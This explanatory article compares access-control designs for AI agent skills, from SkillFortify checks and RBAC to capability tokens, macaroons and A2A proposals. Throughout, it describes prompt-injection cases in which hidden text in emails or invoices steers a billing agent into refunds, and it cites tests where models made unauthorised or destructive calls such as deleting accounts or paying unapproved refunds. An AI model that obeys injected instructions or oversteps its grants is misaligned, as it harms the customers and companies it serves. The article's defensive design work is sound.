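For each resource, SkillFortify compares the access level a package declares with the level it infers from the package's contents. A web address implies at least READ for the network, for example, and a request that sends data implies WRITE. SkillFortify reports a violation if the inferred level is higher than the declared one. If a package for looking up invoices declares READ for the network but contains a script that posts data to a website, the package fails the check.

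The static confinement theorem covers packages that pass. If SkillFortify finds no violations, then for every operation o in the package's code that uses resource r:

level needed by o ≤ I(r) ≤ D(r)

The first inequality holds if the inference never underestimates what an operation needs. The second is the check itself. The proof then extends the limit from single operations to whole programs, because running operations in a row, choosing between them or repeating them adds no new kind of operation.

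Most of the difficulty is in the assumption behind the first inequality. SkillFortify infers access by looking for patterns such as web addresses, shell commands and words for file operations. A script that assembles a web address while it runs may contain no such pattern, and Bhardwaj acknowledges that such cases may need analysis at run time. The theorem also covers only code, but a skill package is partly prose. The proof does not account for a language model that reads "confirm the refund with the customer" and decides to send an email.

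SkillFortify's test results are consistent with these limits. On 270 malicious and 270 harmless packages, it raised no false alarms and scored 96.15% on F1, a combined measure of false alarms and misses. Those figures imply it missed 20 malicious packages. A pass therefore means the package has no violation of the kinds SkillFortify models, which is useful but much weaker than a proof of safety.

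Even perfectly inferred levels would be too coarse for refunds. A package that declares WRITE for the network may send data anywhere, and the levels can't restrict it to the company's payment service.

A second theorem covers packages while they run, so it doesn't need to predict their behaviour. It assumes an environment that checks every action and gives a package access only through permissions it can't forge, which is the central idea of capability tokens. Under those assumptions, no action can exceed the declared level. But Bhardwaj presents this environment as a design for future work, and the first version of SkillFortify doesn't include it.

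### Which package caused the action?

All these limits are harder to apply when an agent has several packages loaded. Suppose the billing agent is using `process-refund`, which is allowed to call the payment service, and `answer-email`, which is allowed to read customers' messages. If the model then calls the payment service, it might be following the refund instructions or a hidden request for money in a customer's email.

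*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) explains that a skill package describes how to reach a goal, but the model chooses the tools at run time. The same package can lead to different tool calls depending on the task, the model and the other text in the context. In all four agents studied, the results of different tools went into one shared context, where each could influence what the model did next.

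Pandey and colleagues had the same problem in their survey. They ran almost every package and recorded what the agent did, but they couldn't tell which actions the package had caused. For a smaller group of packages, they also ran the agent without the package, and it still used the shell and read environment variables.

Pan and colleagues describe SkillGuard as checking each call against the permissions of the whole session. In a session with both `process-refund` and `answer-email`, the agent can use either skill's permissions, whichever one prompted the call. Hidden text in an email could therefore get the agent to use the refund skill's access to the payment service.

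*Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* takes a stricter approach. The agent can freely use only P₁ ∩ P₂, the permissions that both packages have, and the user must explicitly approve anything else. The payment would need approval because `answer-email` has no permission to make one. With this rule, there is no need to work out which package was responsible, but the approval requests become tiresome as the agent loads more packages. A single package with no permissions would empty the shared set, so every action would need approval. Pirch and colleagues warn that people who face too many requests start approving them without much thought.

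One proposal is to give each skill a fresh context with only the data and permissions it needs. For example, a billing agent could hand a refund to a subagent, a separate agent that does one part of the job, and give it only invoice 8841 and access to the payment service. The customer's emails would never enter that context, and any payment call from the subagent would clearly belong to the refund. The subagent should return something simple, such as a refund number, because free text could carry hidden instructions back to the main agent.

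Somebody still has to choose the subagent's permissions, and language models don't yet do this reliably. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) cites one test in which coding agents often left out permissions they needed and included ones they didn't, and another in which models tended to give subagents too much access to files. *SkillScope* (2026) argues that the right permissions can also vary within a single package. For example, `process-refund` needs the payment service when it returns money, but not when it answers whether a customer paid twice.

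With only three billing skills, an engineer can set these limits by hand. They can give the `look-up-invoice` subagent a database login that can only read invoices, and give the `issue-refund` subagent the only key to the payment service.

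## How does it compare with role-based access control?

Role-based access control (RBAC) groups permissions into roles, such as "billing clerk", and gives each employee or program a role. An engineer can set permissions by hand for three skills and two callers, but a company with dozens of each usually uses roles. RBAC has been a US industry standard since 2004, according to NIST, the US standards institute where much of it began.

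A company can use skill names together with RBAC, because a role groups the callers who share a set of permissions and a skill name identifies what one of those permissions is for.

### Users, roles and permissions

The formal model comes from Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues (2001), in *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control*. It starts with sets of users, roles, operations and objects. A permission is an approval to perform an operation on one or more objects. Two relations connect these sets:

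- User assignment, UA ⊆ USERS × ROLES, records which users have which roles.
- Permission assignment, PA ⊆ PERMISSIONS × ROLES, records which permissions each role has.

In role-based access control, users get permissions only through their roles. A user can have several roles, and some or all of them are active in a given *session*. The session's permissions are the union of the permissions of its active roles.

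Roles can also form a hierarchy, in which a senior role inherits the permissions of a junior one. The billing company could define a role `invoice-reader` that contains `look-up-invoice`, and a role `billing-manager` that inherits it and adds `issue-refund` and `close-account`. The support agent would get `invoice-reader`, and the finance agent would get `billing-manager`.

The last part of the model is *separation of duty*, which stops one user from controlling a whole sensitive process. A static rule is a pair (S, n), meaning that no user may have n or more of the roles in the set S. With S = {`refund-requester`, `refund-approver`} and n = 2, nobody can have both roles. A dynamic rule lets a user have both but not activate them in the same session. The formal definition would still let an agent request a refund in one session and approve it in the next. *Role-Based Access Controls* (Ferraiolo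 and Kuhn, 1992) describes a stricter version, in which nobody may authorise a payment that they initiated. To enforce that, the system has to check the user's identity as well as the role.

Separation of duty makes fraud harder because two people must collude, and Ferraiolo and colleagues recommend choosing people with different skills or divergent interests. Two agents that run on the same model and read the same invoice lack these differences, so one piece of text hidden in the invoice might manipulate both. A person would be a better approver for large refunds.

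### The same tool policy written as roles

Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues (1996), in *Role-Based Access Control Models*, describe a role as bringing together users on one side and permissions on the other. A skill fits on the permissions side. The Kubernetes proposal shows how, because it considers writing its tool rules as ordinary Kubernetes roles instead of in the new XAccessPolicy format. For the support agent, leaving out some version labels, the records would look like this:

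```yaml
kind: Role
metadata:
  name: invoice-reader
rules:
- apiGroups: ["agentic.networking.x-k8s.io"]
  resources: ["backends"]
  resourceNames: ["billing-server"]
  verbs: ["look-up-invoice"]
---
kind: RoleBinding
metadata:
  name: support-agent-invoice-reader
subjects:
- kind: ServiceAccount
  name: support-agent
  namespace: default
roleRef:
  kind: Role
  name: invoice-reader
```

The `Role` record is the permission assignment and uses the skill's name as its verb. The `RoleBinding` record is the user assignment. If the company adds ten more support agents, it can bind them all to the same role without listing the skill again.

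These records don't block refund calls by themselves, because Kubernetes checks roles when somebody uses its own API, for example to list or delete running programs. A refund call goes directly from the agent to the billing server. According to the proposal, the company would need software that intercepts each call, parses the MCP message to find the tool's name, and checks with the cluster's authorisation system whether the caller may use that tool. Without that software, the support agent could call `issue-refund` whatever its role.

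Even with roles, the interceptor therefore still has to recognise the skill. An ordinary A2A message has no field for the skill, so the interceptor would have no verb to look up.

### Named procedures in 1987 and 1992

Authorising people for named operations predates the web. In *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, Clark and Wilson (1987) argued that businesses worry more about fraud and error than about secrecy. In their model, people can change important records only by running named programs, called *transformation procedures*, and the system stores each permission as a triple of user, procedure and data. One triple might let Alice run `post-payment` on the customer ledger and the cash account.

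Ferraiolo and Kuhn built roles out of the same material. They defined a role as a set of *transactions*, where a transaction is a transformation procedure together with the data it uses. "Read" isn't a transaction in this sense, but "read savings file" is. Their model has three rules:

1. A user can run a transaction only if the user has an active role.
2. The active role must be one that the user is authorised to take.
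3. The user can run a transaction only if it is authorised for the active role.

Their banking example shows why the procedure's name matters. A teller who records a deposit and a supervisor who corrects an entry need exactly the same read and write access to the same files. The bank therefore needs rules about named transactions, because rules about reading and writing can't separate the two jobs. An endpoint rule for the billing agent fails in a similar way.

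### What a certified procedure guaranteed

Clark and Wilson's procedures came with a guarantee that a skill name lacks. Somebody had to certify that each procedure, when it starts with valid data, also leaves the data valid. In accounting, that could mean that the books balance before and after. For every certified procedure t and state of the data d:

valid(d) ⇒ valid(t(d))

If the books balance at the start, they still balance after any series of certified procedures, so a clerk who chooses which ones to run, and in what order, can't unbalance them. Clark and Wilson also barred whoever certifies a procedure from running it.

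Ferraiolo and Kuhn also relied on this kind of assurance. They pointed out that checking that a transaction changed data correctly can be as complex as the transaction itself, so they wanted transactions to be "certified and trusted" in advance. Their three rules include no separate check on the data because the designer has already fixed what each transaction can use.

When a language model carries out a skill from written instructions, a reviewer can't certify the steps, because the model chooses them at run time. The data the skill can reach isn't fixed either, because the agent can use any login in its session. Ferraiolo and Kuhn described an optional fourth rule for role-based access control that checks which data a procedure may access, which is closer to what such a skill needs.

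If `issue-refund` is fixed code, it restores much of the old guarantee. The code could confirm that the customer paid twice, limit the refund to the excess and record it in the ledger. An engineer could then certify the procedure, and the agent would choose only when to call it and with what arguments.

Microsoft uses a similar division for its cloud network, as Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues (2026) describe in *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure*. More than 20 agents investigate problems but can't write to the core platform or network devices. They make changes there by handing the job to one of more than 60 *playbooks*, fixed sequences of steps that engineers have reviewed and tested. The company reports no unauthorised writes in eight months and says that the system blocked all 47 detected attempts to gain extra privileges.

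That record is encouraging, but it doesn't measure how well the agents chose their playbooks. If an agent runs an approved playbook at the wrong time, its writes are still authorised. In Clark and Wilson's model, a clerk could likewise run a certified payment procedure for a dishonest reason, so the model also required separation of duty.

### Counting the grants

Roles became popular largely because they reduce administrative work. A company with 40 callers and 60 skills has 40 × 60 = 2,400 possible grants of one skill to one caller. If it defines six roles of 15 skills each and gives every caller one role, it has 6 × 15 = 90 permission assignments and 40 user assignments, or 130 in total.

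The 2,400 figure exaggerates the saving because it includes grants the company would never make. Under the role policy, each caller has 15 skills, so the same access would take 40 × 15 = 600 direct grants. Going from 600 records to 130 is still a large reduction.

Ferraiolo, Barkley and Kuhn give the general formula in *A Role-Based Access Control Model and Reference Implementation Within a Corporate Intranet*. If u users need the same p permissions, direct grants take u × p records and a role takes u + p. The role needs fewer records whenever both numbers are greater than two. With only one support agent and one finance agent, roles would add work for the billing company, which would need six records instead of four.

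Roles also make changes easier. When a caller takes on a different job, an administrator removes one role and adds another, instead of revoking up to 15 skills and granting up to 15 others. Ferraiolo, Barkley and Kuhn warn that the more records there are to manage, the more likely somebody is to keep access they should have lost. But a mistake in a role affects every caller who has that role. If an administrator adds `close-account` to a role that seven callers share, all seven can close accounts.

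### Skills a task does not need

The main drawback of roles is that they can give callers more permissions than a task needs. If a caller's role has 15 skills and today's task needs three, the other 12 are unnecessary, and hidden text in an invoice could steer the agent's model toward any of them. The company could define narrower roles, but as roles multiply, they stop reducing the number of assignments. In the extreme case, each of the 40 callers has its own role of 15 skills, which requires 640 assignments, compared with 600 direct grants.

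Sessions offer a partial remedy, since a user can activate only the roles a task requires. Skilder, a commercial product, applies a similar idea to agents. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Stettler, Girardet and colleagues, 2026), written by employees of the company behind Skilder, describes an agent that starts with a list of roles and no business tools. When the agent "learns" a role, the server gives it the role's instructions and unlocks the tools. A setting fixed at the start of the session limits which roles the agent can learn.

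Only that setting firmly limits the agent's authority, because the model chooses among the permitted roles and hidden text could influence its choice. Learned roles also stay available, so the agent's authority grows during a session, much as it does when MCP clients keep adding OAuth scopes.

The company tested the design on six models, using a simulated version of its authorisation system. In one test, a user pressed a support agent to delete other users' accounts, claiming that a manager had approved it. A destructive call ran in 23 of 60 trials when the agent had every tool, and in none when Skilder limited the agent to its support role. Some weaker models had trouble following the steps for learning a role, so they failed tasks that the rules allowed.

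A test with refunds shows what a role leaves out. A user demanded $1,200, and the correct response was to refer the request to somebody else:

| Setup | Limit on the refund amount | Trials handled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Agent with every tool | None | 3 of 60 |
| Coordinator that can call only a support specialist | None | 54 of 60 |
| Skilder support role | $500 per call | 48 of 60 |

The specialist usually behaved well, but its role included the refund tool, so it could have paid the full $1,200. Skilder's limit prevented any refund above $500, but the agent could still use poor judgement within that limit, and in nine trials it paid $500 that nobody had agreed to.

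### Rules about attributes

A limit on the amount belongs to *attribute-based access control*, in which rules test facts about the caller, the action, the resource and the circumstances. AWS's Cedar rule for refunds of up to £50 was an example. The billing company could also allow a lookup only if:

caller.team = "support" and invoice.customer = case.customer

This rule covers every support agent, including new ones, without a separate grant for each. It also restricts which invoices they can read, which the name `look-up-invoice` doesn't. *AC4A* (2026) defines permissions over resources, arranged in a hierarchy of types, instead of over tool calls. The same permissions can then apply whether an agent uses an API or a web browser. The framework only enforces permissions, so somebody still has to decide what they should be.

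*Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) describes an attribute-based proxy for MCP that filters both the tool list and the calls. In a benchmark of 200 adversarial tasks, three models given only prompt instructions made unauthorised calls at rates of 4% to 37%. The proxy prevented all of these calls and added less than two milliseconds per request. This is good evidence for putting rules outside the model, but not for preferring attributes to roles, because a role check at the same proxy could also have refused tools outside the caller's role.

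Attributes make some administrative questions harder to answer, such as who can issue refunds. Under a role system, an administrator looks up which roles include that skill and who has them. Under attribute rules, the answer can depend on the amount, the customer and the time of day. Companies can combine the two, using roles to set the outer limit on access and attributes to narrow it. NIST has described work on revising the role standard to combine them.

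### Permissions that last for one task

A caller can satisfy every rule about its team and the refund amount when its current task doesn't call for a refund at all. Thomas and Sandhu (1997), in *Task-based Authorization Controls (TBAC)*, proposed switching permissions on and off as a task progresses. Their basic unit is the *authorisation step*, modelled on a signature on a paper form. In older models, a permission combines a subject, an object and an action. They add a usage count U and the authorisation step AS:

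P ⊆ S × O × A becomes P ⊆ S × O × A × U × AS

The £40 refund on invoice 8841 would go through these states:

1. **Dormant.** No task has asked for the refund, so the permission doesn't exist.
2. **Invoked.** The support agent's task reaches the point where it needs approval, and the system asks a supervisor.
3. **Valid.** She approves it. The agent can now use `issue-refund` on invoice 8841, with a usage count of one.
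4. **Invalid.** The agent pays the refund, which uses up the count, and the permission ends.

If hidden text later prompts the agent to refund a stranger, the call fails, whereas an unexpired `refund:create` token would have allowed it. The supervisor can also suspend a valid permission and restore it later.

The model can require one step to happen before another, which plain roles can't. Stettler and colleagues tested such a rule with a fictional company whose agents had to offer a customer an extension and then a credit before paying a refund. When agents had every tool and only written instructions about the order, they paid too early in 9 of 30 trials. With Skilder's roles and the same instructions, they did so in 5. When software enforced the order, no early refund went through in either setup, so the protection didn't depend on the roles.

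Thomas and Sandhu designed their model for workflows that a company has planned in advance, whereas an agent often plans as it goes. Auth0's *Intent, Not Just Permissions* suggests asking a language model, before each task starts, which tools the user's request needs. The application records permissions for those tools under the task and deletes them when it ends. But "schedule a meeting" might mean only creating a calendar entry, or also booking a room and notifying the team. Permissions that are too narrow interrupt legitimate work, while broad ones give the agent access it doesn't need. Auth0, which sells authorisation software, says that translating requests into permissions is still an unsolved problem.

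Auth0's sample code also has a gap. It checks whether any current task links the agent to the tool, but not which task the agent is working on. An agent handling a refund and an email at the same time could therefore use the refund tool while working on the email. Thomas and Sandhu avoid this by keeping each authorisation step's permissions separate.

### Do roles suit agents?

Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, argue that RBAC relies on code behaving as intended for its role, and that agents break this assumption because they decide for themselves what to request. They would instead authorize a set of effects within one task, with limits on which data the agent may disclose, to whom, and how much money it may spend. They prove properties of this model under stated assumptions but haven't measured it in a deployed system.

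Their objection is stronger for the program that performs a skill than for the caller that requests it. Ferraiolo and Kuhn's users were people who, like agents, decided for themselves what to do next, and the transactions were the predictable part. The 2001 proposal defines a user as a human being for simplicity, but mentions that the concept could extend to "intelligent autonomous agents". A support agent that can call only certified procedures is in much the same position as a bank teller, although the agent is more likely to obey instructions hidden in an invoice.

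Malik and colleagues also call traditional RBAC insufficient for agents, but roles are central to their own system. One role, `Topology-Writer`, inherits everything in `Topology-Reader` and adds a function for updating configurations, but doesn't allow its use in production environments. An agent can do only what its role, the person it works for and the current situation all allow. They found that permission to call a named function was too broad by itself, because an agent allowed to query devices could map the whole network. Their roles can also limit a function's arguments, and these limits accounted for most of the requests the system refused.

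## How does it compare with capability-based access control?

Roles and gateway rules both depend on a record of who may do what. When a caller names a skill, an enforcement point looks up the caller in that record. In capability-based access control, the caller instead presents a *capability token*, an unforgeable object that identifies a resource and grants the right to use it. An agent can refund invoice 1042 if and only if it holds a token for that refund, whatever its name or role.

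### One table, read two ways

The *access matrix*, which Butler Lampson described in 1971, can represent either approach. It has a row for each subject and a column for each resource, and each cell lists what the subject may do to the resource. If the billing company treats its skills as the resources, the matrix is small:

| | `look-up-invoice` | `issue-refund` | `close-account` |
|---|---|---|---|
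| Support agent | invoke | | |
| Finance agent | invoke | invoke | invoke |

Let M[s, r] be the set of operations that subject s may perform on resource r. The company can store the matrix in two ways:

- By column, each resource r has an *access control list* of pairs (s, M[s, r]). The list for `issue-refund` names only the finance agent.
- By row, each subject s has a *capability list* of pairs (r, M[s, r]). The support agent's list contains only `look-up-invoice`.

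In *Thinking About Capabilities* (2004), Shapiro credits the term "capability" to a 1966 paper by Dennis and Van Horn, *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations*. In the classical definition, a capability is an object's name paired with access rights. The operating system stored these pairs where a program could use them but not edit them, so a program could not give itself new ones.

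Access control lists and capability systems differ in how access changes over time, as Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) point out in *Capability Myths Demolished*. Many people concluded that the two approaches are equivalent because the rows and columns of the matrix hold the same information, but the matrix is only a snapshot. The paper calls this conclusion the Equivalence Myth. An access control list has to refer to subjects by name, so somebody must keep the names up to date. That is manageable for employees but hard for programs that start and stop all day. In practice, the lists name accounts, and everything that runs under an account shares its rights.

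Agents make this problem worse because they can start subagents for jobs that last two minutes. Unless an administrator adds each subagent to the lists, it has to run under its parent's name, with all its parent's skills. With capability tokens, the parent can give the subagent only one token. Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016) proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that access control and object capabilities are fundamentally different.

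### Why a skill name is not a capability token

The name `issue-refund` identifies a skill but doesn't give anyone the right to use it. Any agent or outside attacker can write the name into a request. The authority comes from a separate lookup, in which the gateway checks who the caller is and finds a rule that allows the caller to use the skill.

AGNTCY organises its rules by calling agent, so each rule resembles a row of the access matrix, but the rules aren't capability tokens because the agent never holds or presents them. An OAuth token is closer to a capability, since the caller has to present it and can't forge it. However, a token with the scope `refund:create` doesn't designate an invoice, and the client attaches the same token to every call. Since the request specifies the invoice separately, the invoice and the right to refund it can come from different parties.

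Miller and colleagues use the term *ambient authority* for authority that a program exercises without selecting it. When the finance agent calls a tool through the gateway, the call succeeds or fails without the agent indicating which of its rights it is using or on whose behalf.

### The compiler that overwrote the billing file

The best-known argument for capability tokens comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988). The paper describes how Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, lost a billing file about eleven years earlier.

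Tymshare kept its compiler in a directory called SYSX. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also recorded which language features people used, in a file called `(SYSX)STAT`. To let the compiler write to that file, Tymshare gave it a "home files license", which allowed it to write any file in SYSX.

The same directory held `(SYSX)BILL`, the company's billing information. A user learned the file's name and gave it to the compiler as the place to write debugging output. The user had no right to write to that file, but the compiler did. The operating system checked the compiler's licence and let it overwrite the billing information.

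Hardy considers the obvious fixes and finds a problem with each. The compiler couldn't refuse to write to files in other directories, because users had good reasons to name them. It couldn't refuse everything in SYSX, because some users had legitimate access there. A check for `(SYSX)BILL` alone would leave other sensitive files exposed, and the compiler would need an update for every new one. The code that wrote the debugging output had been correct until the company added the licence.

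Tymshare then added a system call that let a program choose between its own authority and the user's. But some programs needed more than two authorities, and things other than files also needed protecting. By the time Hardy last wrote down the rule for opening a file, it had fourteen "ands" and "ors".

In his diagnosis, the compiler had authority from two sources and no way to keep them apart. It was a *confused deputy*, a program tricked into using its own authority for someone who lacks that authority. With capability tokens, Tymshare would have given the compiler a token for the statistics file, and each user would have supplied one for the debugging file. Each token would have both identified the file and authorised writing to it, so a user with no token for `(SYSX)BILL` could not have named it as the output file.

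### The same trick with a refund

Suppose the finance agent accepts requests from the company's other agents. The support agent, which is only allowed to look up invoices, reads an email containing hidden instructions and asks the finance agent to refund £50 on invoice 1042.

1. The finance agent's language model treats the message as ordinary work and calls `issue-refund`.
2. The gateway reads `finance-agent` from the caller's token and finds a rule that allows the call.
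3. The billing server pays the refund.

The gateway applied its rule correctly, yet an agent with no refund rights obtained a refund. The finance agent is in the same position as the compiler, and its standing permission to issue refunds works like the compiler's home files licence. In a message to a W3C mailing list, Karp describes the same weakness in web services that call other services with only their own credentials. Such a service needs access to everything that any of its users might legitimately name.

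The billing side also cannot discover that the support agent started the job. *A2ABreak* (2026), a security analysis of A2A, finds that the protocol exposes neither the original requester nor the chain of agents that passed the request along. The paper models this loss of identity in TLA+, a language for machine-checked specifications.

If that information were available, the company could limit each request to the rights that everyone in the chain has. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes this rule. The support and finance agents share only `look-up-invoice`, so the refund would fail. But the rule is too strict for some deputies. Hardy's compiler had to write statistics to a file that its users couldn't access, and the rule would have prevented that. It would also prevent the finance agent from paying a refund at the support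 agent's request after checking the invoice itself, which the company may want to allow.

Capability tokens can distinguish these cases. When the finance agent acts only on another agent's behalf, it uses the token that came with the request. The support agent has no refund token to send, so its request doesn't lead to a refund. The finance agent uses its own token for refunds it has checked.

This depends on the finance agent choosing the right token. Miller and colleagues compare a careless deputy to somebody who tries every key on the ring until a door opens. If the finance agent's software tries all its tokens, its own refund token will authorize the support agent's request, which recreates the confused deputy problem. Having ordinary code attach tokens to jobs would be safer than letting the language model pick one.

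### When the agent holding the token is deceived

Suppose the support agent properly holds a token for refunds of up to £50 on invoice 1042, and hidden text in an email leads it to conclude that the customer is owed £50. The refund goes through. The token stops the agent from refunding £500, refunding another invoice or closing the account, but it can't be used to check whether the customer is owed the money.

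Wei and Xiong prove a general version of this. If enforcement points check every call against an accurate description of its effects, nothing an agent reads can make it exceed its grant. But the text can still influence what the agent does within the grant. In their example, an agent may send a summary to Alice, and a document contains an instruction to copy Bob too. The attempt fails if the grant names only Alice, but if the grant names both, the instruction can cause the agent to copy Bob.

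The details a token omits can therefore be as important as those it includes. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined the public code of LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and Stripe's Agent Toolkit, which developers use to build agents. All three can restrict which tools an agent has (the "capability gates" of the title), but none checks by default whether the particular account, customer or amount in a call is authorised.

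He gave LangChain a fixed call that changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's, and the tool ran. His own checkpoint, ScopeGate, refused the same call because the account was not on a list that the operator had written and the model could not edit. In a further test, an attacking model received the reason for each refusal and tried again over 40 rounds. ScopeGate blocked all 29 of its unauthorised attempts. An earlier version let the special value "not a number" past its spending limit, because that value is never greater than the limit. A limit inside a capability token also needs to guard against this kind of bug.

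These limits appear to matter more for cheaper models. In Mellafe Zuvic's summary of a companion benchmark, 12 low-cost models attempted an unauthorised action in 60.3% of trials on average, compared with 18.9% for 15 flagship models. The trials ran in a sandbox, and the figures count attempts rather than successful thefts.

Even precise tokens can't prevent every leak, whatever extra conditions they place on the recipient. *DelegateGuard* (2026) proves that a monitor that checks neither the content nor the quantity of data can't stop leaks to a destination that is authorised and visible to outsiders. For example, if each refund carries a note to the customer, a deceived agent could put someone else's address in the note, so the company would have to inspect the text as well as the token.

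### Narrowing a token with macaroons

*Attenuation* means passing on a narrower form of one's authority. In 2014, researchers at Google introduced *macaroons*, tokens that any holder can narrow without contacting the issuer. A macaroon consists of an identifier, a list of conditions called *caveats*, and a signature. The signature comes from HMAC, a function that combines a key and a message into a short code that nobody can compute without the key.

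Suppose the billing server has a secret key K and issues the finance agent a token for refunds of up to £500. With c₁ as the caveat "amount at most £500", the server computes:

σ₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)

σ₁ = HMAC(σ₀, c₁)

It sends the identifier, c₁ and σ₁, but not σ₀. At 10:00, the finance agent decides to let the support agent handle one small refund. It adds three caveats, using each signature as the key for the next:

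- c₂: the invoice is 1042, so σ₂ = HMAC(σ₁, c₂)
- c₃: the amount is at most £50, so σ₃ = HMAC(σ₂, c₃)
- c₄: the time is before 10:10, so σ₄ = HMAC(σ₃, c₄)

The support agent receives the identifier, all four caveats and σ₄. It can add a fifth caveat but can't remove the fourth, because that would require σ₃, which it can't compute from σ₄. When the token comes back with a refund call, the server recomputes the chain from K, compares the result with σ₄ and checks every caveat against the call.

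| The support agent's call | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| £50 on invoice 1042 at 10:04 | Allow | Meets all four caveats |
| £60 on invoice 1042 at 10:04 | Refuse | Over £50, though under £500 |
| £50 on invoice 1043 at 10:04 | Refuse | Wrong invoice |
| £50 on invoice 1042 at 10:12 | Refuse | Expired |
| £400 on invoice 1042 at 10:04, with an added caveat "at most £5,000" | Refuse | The £50 caveat still applies |

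If A₀ is the set of calls the original token allows and Cᵢ is the set that satisfies caveat i, then after n caveats the token allows

Aₙ = A₀ ∩ C₁ ∩ C₂ ∩ … ∩ Cₙ

This set can only shrink, unlike the scopes an MCP client gathers through step-up authorisation, which only grow. Only the recipient's access is narrowed, and the finance agent still has its £500 token.

Macaroons suit a server that checks its own tokens, because any server with the key K needed to check them can also create them. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) lists an alternative called Biscuit, which also lets holders narrow tokens offline but uses public-key signatures, so a server can check tokens without being able to issue them.

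Ordinary signed web tokens (JWTs) are less flexible. *AIP* (2026) explains that a holder can't narrow one, because any change breaks the signature. Under Cruz's *Agent Authorization Profile (AAP) for OAuth 2.0* (2026), an internet draft that expired in August, the holder returns to the authorisation server for a narrower token, so every organisation in the chain needs such a server. A newer draft, Hassan's *An Attenuated Delegation Profile for Automated Agents* (2026), puts a chain of progressively narrower grants in a request header. The verifier has to check every grant, since the last one could look narrow but still exceed the one before it.

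### The proposal for A2A

Semgrep, which makes code-security software, has proposed adding capability tokens to A2A. The proposal, *SEP: Capability Negotiation for A2A* by kurt-r2c, is in discussion 1404 on the A2A project's GitHub page. It is dated 20 January 2025, presumably by mistake, since A2A didn't launch until that April and Semgrep announced the proposal in January 2026.

An agent would list the kinds of access it can grant on its Agent Card. Before starting a task, the caller would request only what the task needs. Adapted to the refund, the request might look like this:

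```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 1,
  "method": "a2a/capabilities/request",
  "params": {
    "grants": ["refunds:create"],
    "purpose": "Refund a duplicate payment",
    "resourceQuery": {
      "collection": "invoices",
      "filter": { "number": "1042" }
    },
    "expires": "2026-12-05T10:10:00Z"
  }
}
```

The billing agent would issue a token covering only the permissions common to the request, its own grants and the user's access rights. It would also return a *handle* such as `rh_001` in place of the invoice's real identifier. The caller would then invoke a skill by name, using the handle and the token's identifier. To involve another agent, the caller would pass on a narrower version of the token.

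The handles bring the design close to Hardy's remedy, since a caller can't name an invoice without having received a handle for it. The invocation would also have a field for the skill's name, which A2A lacks today. However, the sample invocation carries a short identifier, `cap_7f3a9b`, instead of the token itself. Anyone who learned that identifier could use it unless the billing agent also checks that it gave the identifier to that caller.

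Semgrep suggests introducing the tokens in three phases, with agents first advertising them, then accepting them, and finally requiring them. In the second phase, a call without a token runs with the caller's ordinary rights, so a deceived agent can avoid a narrow token's limits by leaving the token out. Hardy warned about such mixtures, writing that some systems that added capabilities to older mechanisms suffered more from the combined disadvantages than they gained from the combined advantages.

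### Warrants and cA2A

A reply in the same discussion describes Tenuo, a working system related to the proposal, which calls its capability tokens *warrants*. A developer registers each A2A skill with limits on its arguments, and the skill's code runs only if the caller's warrant covers the call. In Tenuo's example, a coordinating agent gives a paper-searching agent a 300-second warrant to fetch web pages from one research site.

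Tenuo ties each warrant to its holder's key, as AGNTCY does in the credential it sketches, so a stolen copy is useless without that key. The receiving agent can check a warrant offline. Tenuo reports that it drafted a formal specification because it met so many difficult cases, including key rotation, revocation and the exact meaning of limits.

Another design, cA2A, adds attenuating credentials to A2A's existing messages. A2A's signed Agent Card helps a caller confirm an agent's identity, but it doesn't limit the authority the caller passes on. According to Wei and Xiong, Poddar, Fulkerson and Siddique tested cA2A's narrowing checks on 5,400 generated chains in a 2026 technical report. The system also rejected credentials replayed within a chain and links spliced in from another chain. Checking took about 0.22 milliseconds per hop, so a chain of five agents would add only about a millisecond.

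Speed depends partly on how expressive the limits are. According to *InterSAGE* (2026), a server checks InterSAGE tokens by intersecting sets and verifying signatures, while AIP tokens carry small logic programs that the server has to run at every hop. The logic programs can express more but require more software at each verifier.

These results suggest that the cryptography is the easier part. Wei and Xiong argue that agents lack a shared vocabulary for the things they narrow. For example, the caveat "amount at most £50" protects the company only if the billing server interprets "amount" as the finance agent did, with the same currency and the same treatment of tax. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) similarly concludes from a survey of existing tools that no current standard closes the gap alone, although the necessary parts exist.

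### Taking a token back

A program can withdraw a capability after sharing it by using a *forwarder*, which is how Miller and colleagues answer the common objection that this is impossible. Instead of giving the support agent direct access to refunds on invoice 1042, the finance agent gives it access to a small program that forwards its calls. The finance agent keeps a switch that turns the forwarding off. The support agent then still has its token, but calls made with it no longer go through, whether they come from the support agent or from anyone it passed the token to.

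In a mailing-list reply, Frantz (2015) quotes Jerry Leichter, who admired their paper but thought that it "cheats a bit" by extending the original model to meet objections. The forwarder is not a strong example of this, since Redell described it in 1974 and it uses only ordinary references between programs. In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro trace the objection to analyses that considered only which program has access to what, and so missed what the forwarder does with the calls it receives.

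Forwarders are less convenient for agents in different companies, because somebody has to keep the forwarder running and every call has to pass through it. If the support agent instead holds a signed token that the billing server checks offline, withdrawing the token requires the server to check a list of cancelled tokens on each call. Cruz suggests that cancelling one token could cancel every token derived from it. The simplest protection is to make tokens expire quickly, though the agent then needs a new one for each job.

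### Copied tokens and keys

Another objection is that capability systems can't stop authority from spreading. In 1984, Boebert described a program that writes its capability into a shared file, where a second program can copy it and use it. Miller and colleagues reply that most capability systems keep capabilities separate from data, so a program can't write one into an ordinary file.

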